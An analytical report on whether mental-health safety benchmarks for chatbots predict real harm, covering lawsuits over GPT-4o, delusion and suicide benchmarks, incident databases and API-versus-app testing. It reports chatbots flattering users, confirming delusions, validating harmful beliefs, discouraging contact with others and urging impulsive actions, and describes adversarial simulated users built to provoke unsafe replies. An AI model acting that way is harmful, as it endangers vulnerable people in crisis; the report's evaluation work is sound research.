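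Lawsuits probably also cluster by company, so two suits over GPT-4o are not independent observations. The Tech Justice Law Project took part in both the Raine and the Carrier suits. Once lawyers have worked out a legal theory and studied a company's history, a second suit against that company is easier to bring than a first one against a competitor.

Other benchmarks give little sign that GPT-4o was far worse than other models. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusion grows over 12 messages. A judge model rated, from 0 to 2, how far each model confirmed the delusion and how far it helped with harmful requests. It also counted how often each model suggested getting help, up to six times per conversation.

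| Model | Confirmed delusions | Enabled harm | Suggested help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.26 | 0.76 | 1.44 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| o4-mini | 0.81 | 0.59 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |

Three models confirmed delusions more than GPT-4o did. The order at the top of the table is uncertain, because with 16 conversations per model the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash is only about 1.2 standard errors. Still, someone who had only these scores would not pick GPT-4o as the model most likely to lead to lawsuits. Transluce found Opus 4 about as bad as GPT-4o, which that person would not have expected either, because the related model Sonnet 4 did best. In another study, reported in Futurism's *Hammer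 of Witches*, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 all had a "high-risk, low-safety" profile.

Benchmark scores match recorded harm most closely for Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. In 2026, Liao and colleagues tested it along with Replika, another companion app, and four general chatbots. A judge model counted red flags, such as validating harmful beliefs or discouraging contact with other people. The companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general chatbots. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2024, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Despite Character.AI's smaller user base, the list of 18 cases includes the deaths of two of its users, aged 13 and 14, compared with three cases involving ChatGPT in which somebody died.

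Unlike chatbot E's record, this one would still be bad after dividing by the number of users, which makes it the most suggestive evidence so far that bad scores go with more harm. But the evidence has serious gaps. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues collected exactly three cases for each of six conditions, so their list can't provide rates. Character.AI's users are disproportionately adolescents, who may be at higher risk whichever app they use. And Liao and colleagues tested a newer model, years after the two deaths.

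### The tests GPT-4o passed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got past the company's checks. One of its several changes trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations, which run before release on fixed datasets, "generally looked good", and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, where a small share of them received it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April, after finding that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

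This is weak evidence that benchmarks fail to predict harm. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, so they couldn't have detected it. OpenAI also doesn't say how many people were harmed during those few days, so there is no outcome to compare with the scores.

The update can't explain Raine's death either, because he died on 11 April, two weeks before the rollout. By then OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, so people in different lawsuits may have talked to quite different versions. A comparison that treats GPT-4o as a single data point ignores these differences, and a benchmark usually tests whichever version the API still offers.

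The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts", although it had designed the model for long conversations, and so created an "illusion of perfect safety scores". According to PPC Land's summary of the complaint, GPT-4o correctly identified self-harm content 100% of the time in single-prompt tests but only 73.5% in multi-turn dialogues. The complaint cites as its source for these results the GPT-5 system card, a safety document that OpenAI published with that model in August 2025, four months after Raine died. The family also alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's release to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The Carrier complaint similarly alleges that the company squeezed months of safety testing into one week.

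If the two percentages are right, the single-prompt test was useless for comparing models at least as good as GPT-4o, because none of them could score higher than it did. The multi-turn test left room for differences, but one death isn't enough evidence to tell whether it would have predicted harm.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that Raine had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used the chatbot, and that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content. These two counts could both be accurate, in which case the conversations the family is suing over would have scored well on a benchmark that measures whether a system notices risk and recommends help. The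 *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* accuses the company of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Even a verdict for the family would concern one death and wouldn't show how often replies like those Raine received injure people.

In October 2025, OpenAI published results for two evaluations, on mental health and emotional reliance, that hadn't existed when it launched the August version of GPT-5. The August version, when later tested, scored 0.273 out of 1 for mental health, even though it had scored 0.874 and 0.805 on two self-harm tests. The October version scored 0.926 for mental health. OpenAI uses deliberately challenging prompts and warns that error rates on them are "not representative of average production traffic", so the August score doesn't mean that the model mishandled 73% of real conversations about mental health. OpenAI now also simulates long conversations about mental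 health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

### What the benchmarks have been checked against

Several mental-health benchmarks have validation studies, but they mostly compare one reading of a transcript with another. For VERA-MH, Spring Health's suicide-risk benchmark, Bentley and colleagues compared the judge model with clinicians and found good agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the scoring rules, and the conversations came from only three chatbots. The comparison is a reasonable way to check whether a judge model applies the rules as clinicians would, but it provides no evidence that the rules separate harmful replies from harmless ones.

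SIM-VAIL, the audit of nine chatbots with 30 types of simulated user, has had more thorough checks. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, report that two judge models from different companies gave closely correlated scores (r = 0.91) and that scores changed little when they repeated the simulations. They also asked 27 clinicians to rate individual exchanges. The clinicians often disagreed about which replies were concerning. Their ratings correlated at only 0.41 with one another's, slightly lower than their correlation with the judge model's (0.49).

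Weilnhammer and colleagues also claim support for "criterion validity", which in psychology usually means that a test agrees with some outside standard. When the standard is a later outcome, this is called predictive validity. In SIM-VAIL, the standard is a set of ratings by Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist and the paper's first author, of the same simulated conversations that the judge model rated. The two sets of ratings agreed at 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. This supports the judge model's ratings, but it can't show whether chatbots with better scores do less harm to real users. Belli and colleagues use the term in much the same way for VERA-MH, to mean how well a judge model can replace human judges.

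SIM-VAIL's conversations are also deliberately adversarial. The model playing the user is instructed to provoke an unsafe reply, and the conversation stops when that model judges it has succeeded, or after ten exchanges. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a chatbot that is easily provoked into unsafe replies by a determined tester might still respond safely to most vulnerable people, who aren't trying to provoke them.

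The study by Liao and colleagues tested the public apps, which is closer to what people use. It ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each, with six personas who are either thinking about suicide or planning it. Six experts reviewed the definitions in the scoring rules and agreed with nearly all of them, although a third of the experts objected to the definition of "substituting professional care". They didn't rate any conversations, so their agreement doesn't show that the judge model applied the rules correctly.

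None of these evaluations, nor Transluce's or Au Yeung and colleagues', correlates its scores with deaths, psychotic episodes or other harm outcomes across chatbots.

### Which chatbots get tested

The chatbots with existing scores are an unusual sample, because researchers test those that are famous, have been in the news, and are still available. Liao and colleagues, for example, chose products with public interfaces and many vulnerable users, and added Grok because it had reached 17.8% of the American chatbot market. These criteria are sensible for a safety test, but they can badly distort a correlation between benchmark scores and real-world harm.

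One distortion is range restriction. If the chatbots in a sample all have similar scores, there is little variation for the harm to follow, and the correlation shrinks even if the score matters a great deal. When r is the correlation among all chatbots and u is the spread of scores in the sample divided by the spread among all chatbots, the expected correlation in the sample is:

$$r_{\text{sample}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

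A correlation of 0.7 would fall to 0.44 in a sample with half the normal spread of scores. A study would then need about 38 chatbots rather than 14 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 are an extreme case because their rates of reinforcing delusions are so close that differences in users, time on the market and publicity could easily outweigh any effect of the score. The newest models will pose the same problem in studies of suicide, since they almost never endorse it in Transluce's simulations.

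Adding older models widens the range, but they have both worse scores and more lawsuits than newer ones. Newer models have fewer lawsuits partly because lawsuits take time. Raine's parents sued four months after his death, and a model from July 2026 had been out for only a few weeks when Transluce published its results. Age alone would therefore produce a correlation between bad scores and lawsuits, even if all the models were equally dangerous.

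Selecting chatbots based on the harm linked to them is worse, because it can create a correlation where none exists. Imagine 100 chatbots, half of them with bad scores, where one in ten is linked to a death regardless of its score. Five bad scorers and five good scorers are then linked to a death. Researchers test those ten because they are in the news. For comparison, they add ten market leaders with a reputation for safety, all of which score well and have no linked deaths. In this sample, all five bad scorers are linked to a death, compared with five of the fifteen good scorers, a correlation of 0.58. The sample leaves out the 45 bad scorers with no linked deaths, because nobody had a reason to test them.

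Something similar may be happening with companion apps. The paper by Liao and colleagues opens with the deaths that made these apps notorious, and three of the eight configurations they tested are from Character.AI. If the many smaller companion apps also score badly but have no deaths on record, Character.AI's bad score is less informative about its record than it seems.

### Tests built from the cases they should predict

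Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built their test from reported harms. They used GPT-5 to summarize what the chatbot did in each of their 18 cases and what happened to the person. GPT-5 then generated 120 variations on each case, with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, for a total of 2,160 scenarios. The researchers ran four models through these scenarios, and a judge model rated whether each reply made things better or worse. About 37% of the replies made things worse. GPT-5 did best, with 87% of its replies making things better, and Euryale, a model popular for role-play, did worst, with 26%.

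Real cases are a good starting point for deciding what to test. Raine's conversations, for instance, developed over months, which a test designer might not have thought of. But the same cases can't also serve as evidence that the test predicts harm. If someone ran GPT-4o through the scenarios based on Raine's case, found that it did badly, and cited his death as confirmation, the validation would be circular, because his case was used to design the test. Almost any test would look good if validated this way. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues don't claim that their scores predict harm, and say they want to find weaknesses rather than rank models.

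The judge model's input in this study also included a description of each scenario and the harm it was expected to lead to, which may have made the model more likely to rate a reply as harmful. Because every case in the collection ended badly or might have, there is no way to tell how often similar conversations end well.

The list of cases counts two people twice. A man whom police shot in Florida appears under both addiction and homicide, and a Replika user who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II appears under both homicide and psychosis. One of the anorexia cases is a test by researchers posing as teenagers, which raises the same problem as the OECD entry about simulated psychosis. The list therefore contains at most 15 separate real cases.

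DelusionEval has a similar limit. It replays transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, so those people's experiences can't also serve as evidence that its scores predict harm. Moore and colleagues caution that a strong result isn't evidence that a model is clinically safe. A fair check would use harms that became known after the benchmark was finished, preferably among users of other chatbots.

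### The case for simulated users

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to test chatbots on simulated users. Transluce argues that simulation can reveal risks without exposing anyone in crisis to them, and that it allows comparisons that are impossible with real people, because no two users have the same conversation. It would be unethical to run an experiment that gave suicidal people a worse chatbot. And if regulators waited for enough deaths to validate a benchmark, they couldn't use it to prevent those deaths.

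Simulation also supports some causal conclusions. If the same simulated users get worse replies from one model than from another, the difference comes from the models and not from who uses them. Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the effect of a single reply. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a simulated conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than when the same conversation continued without the change, and the difference lasted for at least five more exchanges.

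This is good evidence of how chatbots behave but much weaker evidence of how they affect people. A simulated user's replies are a language model's prediction of what a distressed person would say. Real people might ignore a bad reply, talk to a friend or close the app, and some might react far more strongly than any simulation. Clinical knowledge fills part of this gap for the behaviours whose effect on people in crisis is well understood. Few people would need statistics on deaths to object to a chatbot that encourages suicide. Clinical knowledge helps less with the exploratory behaviours, such as writing fiction about suicide, which could be a warning sign or a harmless hobby depending on the user.

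Data on real conversations can narrow the gap further. Along with its evaluation, Transluce released a dataset on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. The dataset could help researchers give common situations more weight than rare ones, but it doesn't show what happened to people after the conversations.

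## Counting self-harm incidents linked to chatbots

Most public information about people who came to harm after talking to a chatbot is in incident databases, which collect news reports of harm linked to AI. The AI Incident Database, where contributors submit articles and human editors sort them into incidents, had about 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news articles, had about 9,200. Neither requires proof that AI caused the harm. The AI Incident Database, for instance, accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event".

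In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used both databases to study whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous for people thinking about self-harm.

### How twelve records became 110,025 cases

Mengesha and colleagues first asked in how many conversations per calendar year an American user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. "Harm" in their study therefore means a bad reply, whether or not anyone was hurt.

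A language model then checked whether the people and event in each AI Incident Database record fitted the question, and estimated a minimum and maximum number of cases for each record. It found two full matches for 2024, both individual suicides, and counted two cases. It found twelve full matches for 2025 and counted between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

Six of the twelve were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were reports of safety tests. The other three were composite reports, which describe a general pattern or many cases at once. Two of these accounted for almost the entire total. One was about chatbot personas designed to encourage harm, and the other was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

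The report on personas appears to be the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975*, whose title begins "At Least 10,000 AI Chatbots". If so, it accounts for all but 14 of the 10,014 cases at the lower end. But the only article in that record, CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors*, uses the figure of 10,000 for chatbots advertised as sexualised personas of minors. It also describes "self-harm buddies" but gives no number for them. The 10,000 is therefore not a count of self-harm chatbots or of conversations. The language model could easily have missed this, because its default input was the record's title, description and list of parties, not the article.

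*Incident 1253* reports OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence each week. The record also mentions users who died or were hospitalized, but the estimate mainly measures exposure. It counts people whom a bad reply could hurt, most of whom may have received good replies. The AI Incident Database has one record for all these users and one for the death of Adam Raine. Counting records therefore gives the two equal weight, but if cases are added up instead, Raine's death barely changes the total.

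Mengesha and colleagues recognise that the composites caused the jump, and use the totals only as a lower limit on harm. They also compared the records chosen by the language model with those chosen by human raters. Chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.81 between the model and the raters, and was 0.68 among the raters themselves. However, this small check covered which records match, and the problem was in the number of cases assigned to each record.

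The OECD monitor had 8 full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Some duplicates arise because the monitor groups articles in four-day windows, so later coverage of an event can become a new incident. For example, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025), an entry from 6 November, covers seven lawsuits in California, and *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), from 11 November, apparently covers the same seven.

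### Test results in the outcome data

Three of the twelve matches are safety tests, which are a particular problem for anyone validating a benchmark. Testers got chatbots to produce bad replies, and the reports of their tests ended up in an incident database. The tests arguably shouldn't have matched, because the question concerned users who seek support.

The OECD monitor has another entry like the one on simulated psychosis mentioned earlier. *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) covers a study in which psychologists and researchers tested ChatGPT on simulated patients. The entry is labeled an "AI incident", although the monitor has a separate category for hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. One of its automatically generated explanations describes the harm as "realized and documented through the research study's findings".

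In a hypothetical set of ten chatbots, five fail a safety test and five pass. The numbers of real incidents in each group are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, so the correlation (r) between failing the test and incidents is 0. Journalists then publish one story about each failure, and a database records each story as an incident. The chatbots that failed now have 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 recorded incidents, and r rises to 0.62 although no one else has come to harm.

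Researchers can correct the count by reading the records and removing those that describe tests, which is feasible for twelve records but tedious for thousands. Removing the tests and composites leaves six matches for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, spread across all the chatbots involved.

### Estimating harm without incident records

Because the databases miss most bad replies, Mengesha and colleagues made a separate estimate from published usage figures. They estimated that about 34 million Americans used a chatbot each week in January 2024, rising to 243 million by December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to all chatbots in both years. For 2024, an average of about 50 million weekly users gives 75,000 such conversations a week, or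 roughly 4 million in the year.

They then estimated how many of these conversations went badly. They assumed, based on OpenAI's published comparisons of its models, that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
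| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Mengesha and colleagues classify this trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per exposure is falling. To allow for errors, they simulated the possible trends, assuming that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6%, and "escalating", where both exposure and harm per exposure grow, 9.8%. Even if the classification is right, the number of bad replies rose by two thirds.

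Since the 0.15% stays constant, the whole fall in harm per exposure comes from the assumed failure rates. Those rates come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, so the actual number of bad replies in 2024 could be far below 2.4 million. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides some independent support for the direction of the trend, estimating a 65% fall in non-compliant replies about suicide and self-harm after the company's safeguards and model update.

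These estimates can't serve as the outcome in a study of whether benchmarks predict harm, because a correlation between a benchmark and the 2.4 or 4 million would largely be a correlation between one test and another.

### Exposure, harm and the chance of a record

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw incident count mixes three things, which can be written as a product:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per exposure} \times \text{chance of a record}$$

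A safety benchmark is supposed to predict only the middle term. In this invented example, two chatbots are equally dangerous per user, but one has ten times as many recorded incidents:

| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 50 million |
| People harmed per million users | 2 | 2 |
| People harmed | 200 | 100 |
| Chance that a case gets a record | 10% | 2% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 2 |
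| Recorded incidents per million users | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Dividing by the number of users, as in the earlier example with five chatbots, removes only the twofold difference in exposure, so X still looks five times as dangerous as Y. If Y really harmed 10 people per million, five times as many as X, the two would have the same recorded rate.

Smaller differences at each stage of reporting can produce a fivefold difference in the chance that a case enters a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definitions. If X's cases have a 68% chance of passing each stage and Y's have a 52% chance, about 10% of X's cases and 2% of Y's enter the database.

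Cases are most likely to be counted when they are sudden and dramatic, involve a consumer product, and have English-speaking victims or families with the means to speak up. A teenager's suicide after months of messages to a famous chatbot is therefore more likely to be counted than the case of someone who slowly withdraws from friends while using an obscure companion app, or of someone whose family never looks at the chat history.

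Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing two periods is safer than relying on a single count, because biases that stay the same cancel out. If the databases record 10% of cases in both years, a doubled count means that harm has doubled. But families, lawyers and reporters probably learned from the first lawsuits to check chat histories, which would raise the count even if harm stayed constant. In comparisons between chatbots, the biases cancel only if each chatbot's cases are equally likely to be recorded.

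### Who uses which chatbot

Even a complete count of harms, divided by the number of users, could mislead. Suppose that on each of two chatbots, 50 in every million users in crisis come to harm each year, compared with 1 in every million other users. If 2% of the first chatbot's users are in crisis and 20% of the second's are, the first would have about 2 harms per million users each year and the second about 11, although neither is more dangerous for any given person. If the second chatbot also had the worse benchmark score, the score would appear to predict harm.

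Real products do have different user populations. Character.AI, for example, has many adolescent users. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers. In a 2025 survey they cite, 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 12% used them specifically for emotional support. Comparing products within the same group of users, such as teenagers or people in crisis, would remove much of this confounding, but databases rarely have enough cases and companies rarely publish the user numbers.

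Hours of use are harder to adjust for. Someone who talks to a companion app for three hours a night has more opportunity to come to harm than someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe. Counting harms per hour rather than per user may be fairer if lonely people simply spend more time on the app. But if the app's flattery keeps them awake until three in the morning, the long hours are part of how it harms them, and dividing by hours would hide that. Morrin and colleagues cite surveys that link heavier chatbot use with worse mental health, but such a link could arise either way.

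A comparison of products is also weak evidence about individual people. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a pattern across groups holds for the individuals in them. Suppose three chatbots give bad replies to 10%, 20% and 30% of their users in crisis, and 10, 20 and 30 of every 100,000 of those users die, respectively. The rates of bad replies and deaths are perfectly correlated across the chatbots, yet on each chatbot, the users in crisis who got a bad reply might be no more likely to die than the rest. This would happen if the replies had no effect and the chatbot with the most bad replies attracted the people at highest risk.

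Researchers could also miss a real effect. Even if bad replies doubled the risk of suicide for everyone who received them, the chatbot that gave the most bad replies could have the fewest deaths because its users were mostly office workers with a low risk to begin with. To tell these situations apart, researchers need to know which people got which replies and what happened to them afterwards.

Mengesha and colleagues treat all ages alike in their estimates and assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They warn that this may mask different trends in different groups, and that the assumption about other chatbots matters more as OpenAI's share of users falls, from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. A "mitigating" trend across all users could hide a worsening one among teenagers on companion apps.

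### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

The best public data on exposure come from OpenAI. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. If the shares hadn't changed by then, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown signs of suicidal planning and 630,000 possible signs of psychosis or mania.

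These figures are a much better denominator than the total number of users, but OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods and users change. Because such conversations are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the figures. Suppose that 0.10% of users really show signs of suicidal planning, and OpenAI's detection system finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users in total, and nearly half of the flags would be wrong.

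The shares are also weekly, and many of the same people probably appear in several weeks, so multiplying by 52 would not give the number of people in a year. The two groups overlap. OpenAI's October post doesn't break the shares down by age or country, so the confounding by age remains.

The figures cover only one company, which is the main gap for comparing chatbots. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Gemini, the second most popular chatbot, had no equivalent figure as of May 2026. Even if Google published one, the two shares would be comparable only if both companies used similar definitions and equally strict detection. Otherwise the company with the more sensitive system would seem to have more users in crisis, and dividing incidents by that number would make its chatbot look safer.

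### Attributing a death to a chatbot

A chatbot caused a death if the person would have lived had it replied differently, but a transcript can't show what would have happened then. If one in 1,000 of the 1.35 million people who show signs of suicidal planning to ChatGPT in a week died over the following year whatever it wrote, there would be 1,350 deaths. Each person would leave a chat history about suicide, which their family might see as evidence that ChatGPT was to blame.

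OpenAI's defence in the Raine case is that Raine was at risk long before he used ChatGPT. This is relevant but doesn't rule out causation, because a chatbot can make things worse for someone already at risk. Such people seem the most likely to harm themselves because of a bad reply.

Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate how many deaths something caused without knowing which ones. If bad replies raised the risk of suicide by half, one third of the suicides among people who received them would be due to the replies. Incident databases alone can't support this kind of estimate, because it requires a comparison with similar people who got better replies, and the databases contain only people who came to harm.

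Incident counts also leave out suicides that a chatbot prevented. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents. A chatbot that talks many people out of suicide and fails a few could have a worse incident record than one that people in crisis never use.

### What companies have to report

New laws will provide more data, but little of it will be about people who came to harm. The EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. The authorities that receive these reports don't have to combine or publish them, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a few leading developers. They cover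 catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over AI, so one user's suicide would not normally qualify.

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, though the laws cover different products, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). California's SB 243 requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service and what protocols they have for handling suicidal thoughts. The report can include only these items and no personal information about users, according to the text of the law in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22603*. The state will post the data online. Oregon and Washington require operators to publish similar information themselves, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*.

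The number of referrals depends on how many users are in crisis and how often the chatbot detects it. An operator with 10,000 referrals might have had 10,000 crisis conversations and detected them all, or 100,000 and missed nine in ten. A chatbot that never detected a crisis would make no referrals. Referrals would be an even worse measure of harm, because benchmarks such as VERA-MH reward chatbots for guiding people to human help, so the chatbots with the best scores could appear to be the most harmful.

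California added a law on children's use of chatbots in September 2026. It requires operators either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. Operators that determine ages could in principle separate teenagers' crisis conversations from adults', which would help reduce confounding by age. But the report that SB 243 requires does not include ages, total users or deaths.

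Morrin and colleagues propose collecting the missing information through health services. Clinicians would file brief reports of episodes they suspect a chatbot contributed to, patients could agree to donate their transcripts, and researchers would ideally link these to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. To test benchmarks, such a system would also need to include chatbot users who stayed well and record which chatbot and version each person used.

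## Testing the model and testing the deployed product

Even if health services recorded which chatbot each patient had used, researchers could compare those records only with benchmark scores for the same product, and most published scores are for something slightly different. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), for instance, describe SIM-VAIL as an audit of AI chatbots, but they ran it through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' APIs. Most researchers do something similar because a script can hold thousands of conversations through an API overnight, while testing an app means opening accounts, typing into a web page and staying under usage limits.

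A few research groups have now tested the same chatbots both ways, and one company has compared its chatbot's test results with real conversations.

### The same prompts through the API and the app

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran nine benchmarks on seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between March and May 2026. A program typed each prompt into the ordinary chat website and sent the same prompt to the closest matching model in the API within seconds, so that an update in between couldn't explain a difference. The researchers switched off memory and personalisation, opened a new chat for every prompt, and ran everything five times. Six benchmarks cover general abilities such as school maths and common sense, and the other three cover social bias, sycophancy and expert knowledge.

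Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower in the app than through the API (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the app, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. They were also slightly less consistent there. Two runs of the same item were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the app, compared with 96.9% through the API.

API scores would still rank the systems correctly if every system lost exactly 3.4 points, but the loss varied a lot, especially on the sycophancy test, the closest of the nine to the behaviour at issue in the lawsuits. Each item is a pair of posts by someone asking whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Forum readers had sided with the writer of the original post. The altered post reverses the roles, so the writer is at fault. A model that sides with the writer both times is agreeing with whoever asks. The score is the share of 100 pairs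 on which the model avoided this.

| System | API score | App score | API rank | App rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 86.6% | 78.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 66.8% | 2 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 75.6% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 68.1% | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 66.2% | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6% | 44.2% | 6 | 7 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 70.6% | 7 | 3 |

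The average loss was about 12 points, but Haiku lost 28, while GPT 5.3 Instant gained 3 and went from last place to third. Some of that rise in rank may be luck, because only about four pairs out of 100 separate third place from sixth in the app. The change relative to Haiku is harder to attribute to luck, because Haiku looked slightly less sycophantic than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but was 26 points worse in the app.

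Wang and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the API ranking matches the app ranking. The correlation was 0.50 for the sycophancy test and averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. It was lowest for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (0.07), and highest for the test of expert knowledge and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions (both 0.96).

The lowest rank correlations are weak evidence of a difference between APIs and apps. On GSM8K, all seven systems scored between 97.9% and 99.1% through the API, a range of about three of the 237 problems. The ranking would probably change just as much if someone repeated the API test with new problems of the same kind. The same is true of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with a rank correlation of 0.11, where about three questions out of 96 separate the best system from the worst. On the test of expert knowledge,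 by contrast, API scores ranged from 14% to 63%, and only two neighbouring systems swapped places.

Each correlation also rests on just seven systems. With seven, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and only the two values of 0.96 do. The 95% interval around 0.07 runs from roughly -0.7 to 0.8. Averaging over nine benchmarks would help more if they didn't all test the same seven systems from three companies. So scores clearly change between the API and the app, but it's much less clear how well rankings carry over.

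One possible cause of the differences is the hidden instructions that companies put in front of every conversation in their apps. Wang and colleagues added publicly available versions of these instructions to the API prompts. The models' answers became less consistent, much as they are in the app, but overall their accuracy came no closer to the app's. On the sycophancy test, the instructions raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 79% to 88%, further from its app score of 68%, and lowered Gemini 3 Flash Fast's from 86% to 56%, well past its app score of 67%. Changing the settings that control randomness had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight comparisons.

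Outside researchers can't yet make an API imitate the app well. They also can't be sure that the app runs the same version of the model, which Wang and colleagues name as a central limitation. The cause of the gap between the API and the app matters less for predicting harm than for explaining the gap, because users get the app's replies whatever produced them.

### ChatGPT and delusional users

Most prompts in that audit were exam questions, with no conversation before them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested situations closer to those that have led to lawsuits. It used 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, 14 with each model through each route. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user interested in conspiracy theories, pseudoscience or delusional ideas. For the app conversations, research assistants copied messages back and forth by hand. Two research assistants then rated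 every reply for four bad behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four good ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 was slightly worse in the app. In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, and the other ratios imply that it showed around six times as much through the API. Someone who tested only the API would therefore have picked the right model but overestimated the improvement by a factor of about two. Ranking the models correctly is also weak evidence for API testing, because with only two models a random guess would be right half the time.

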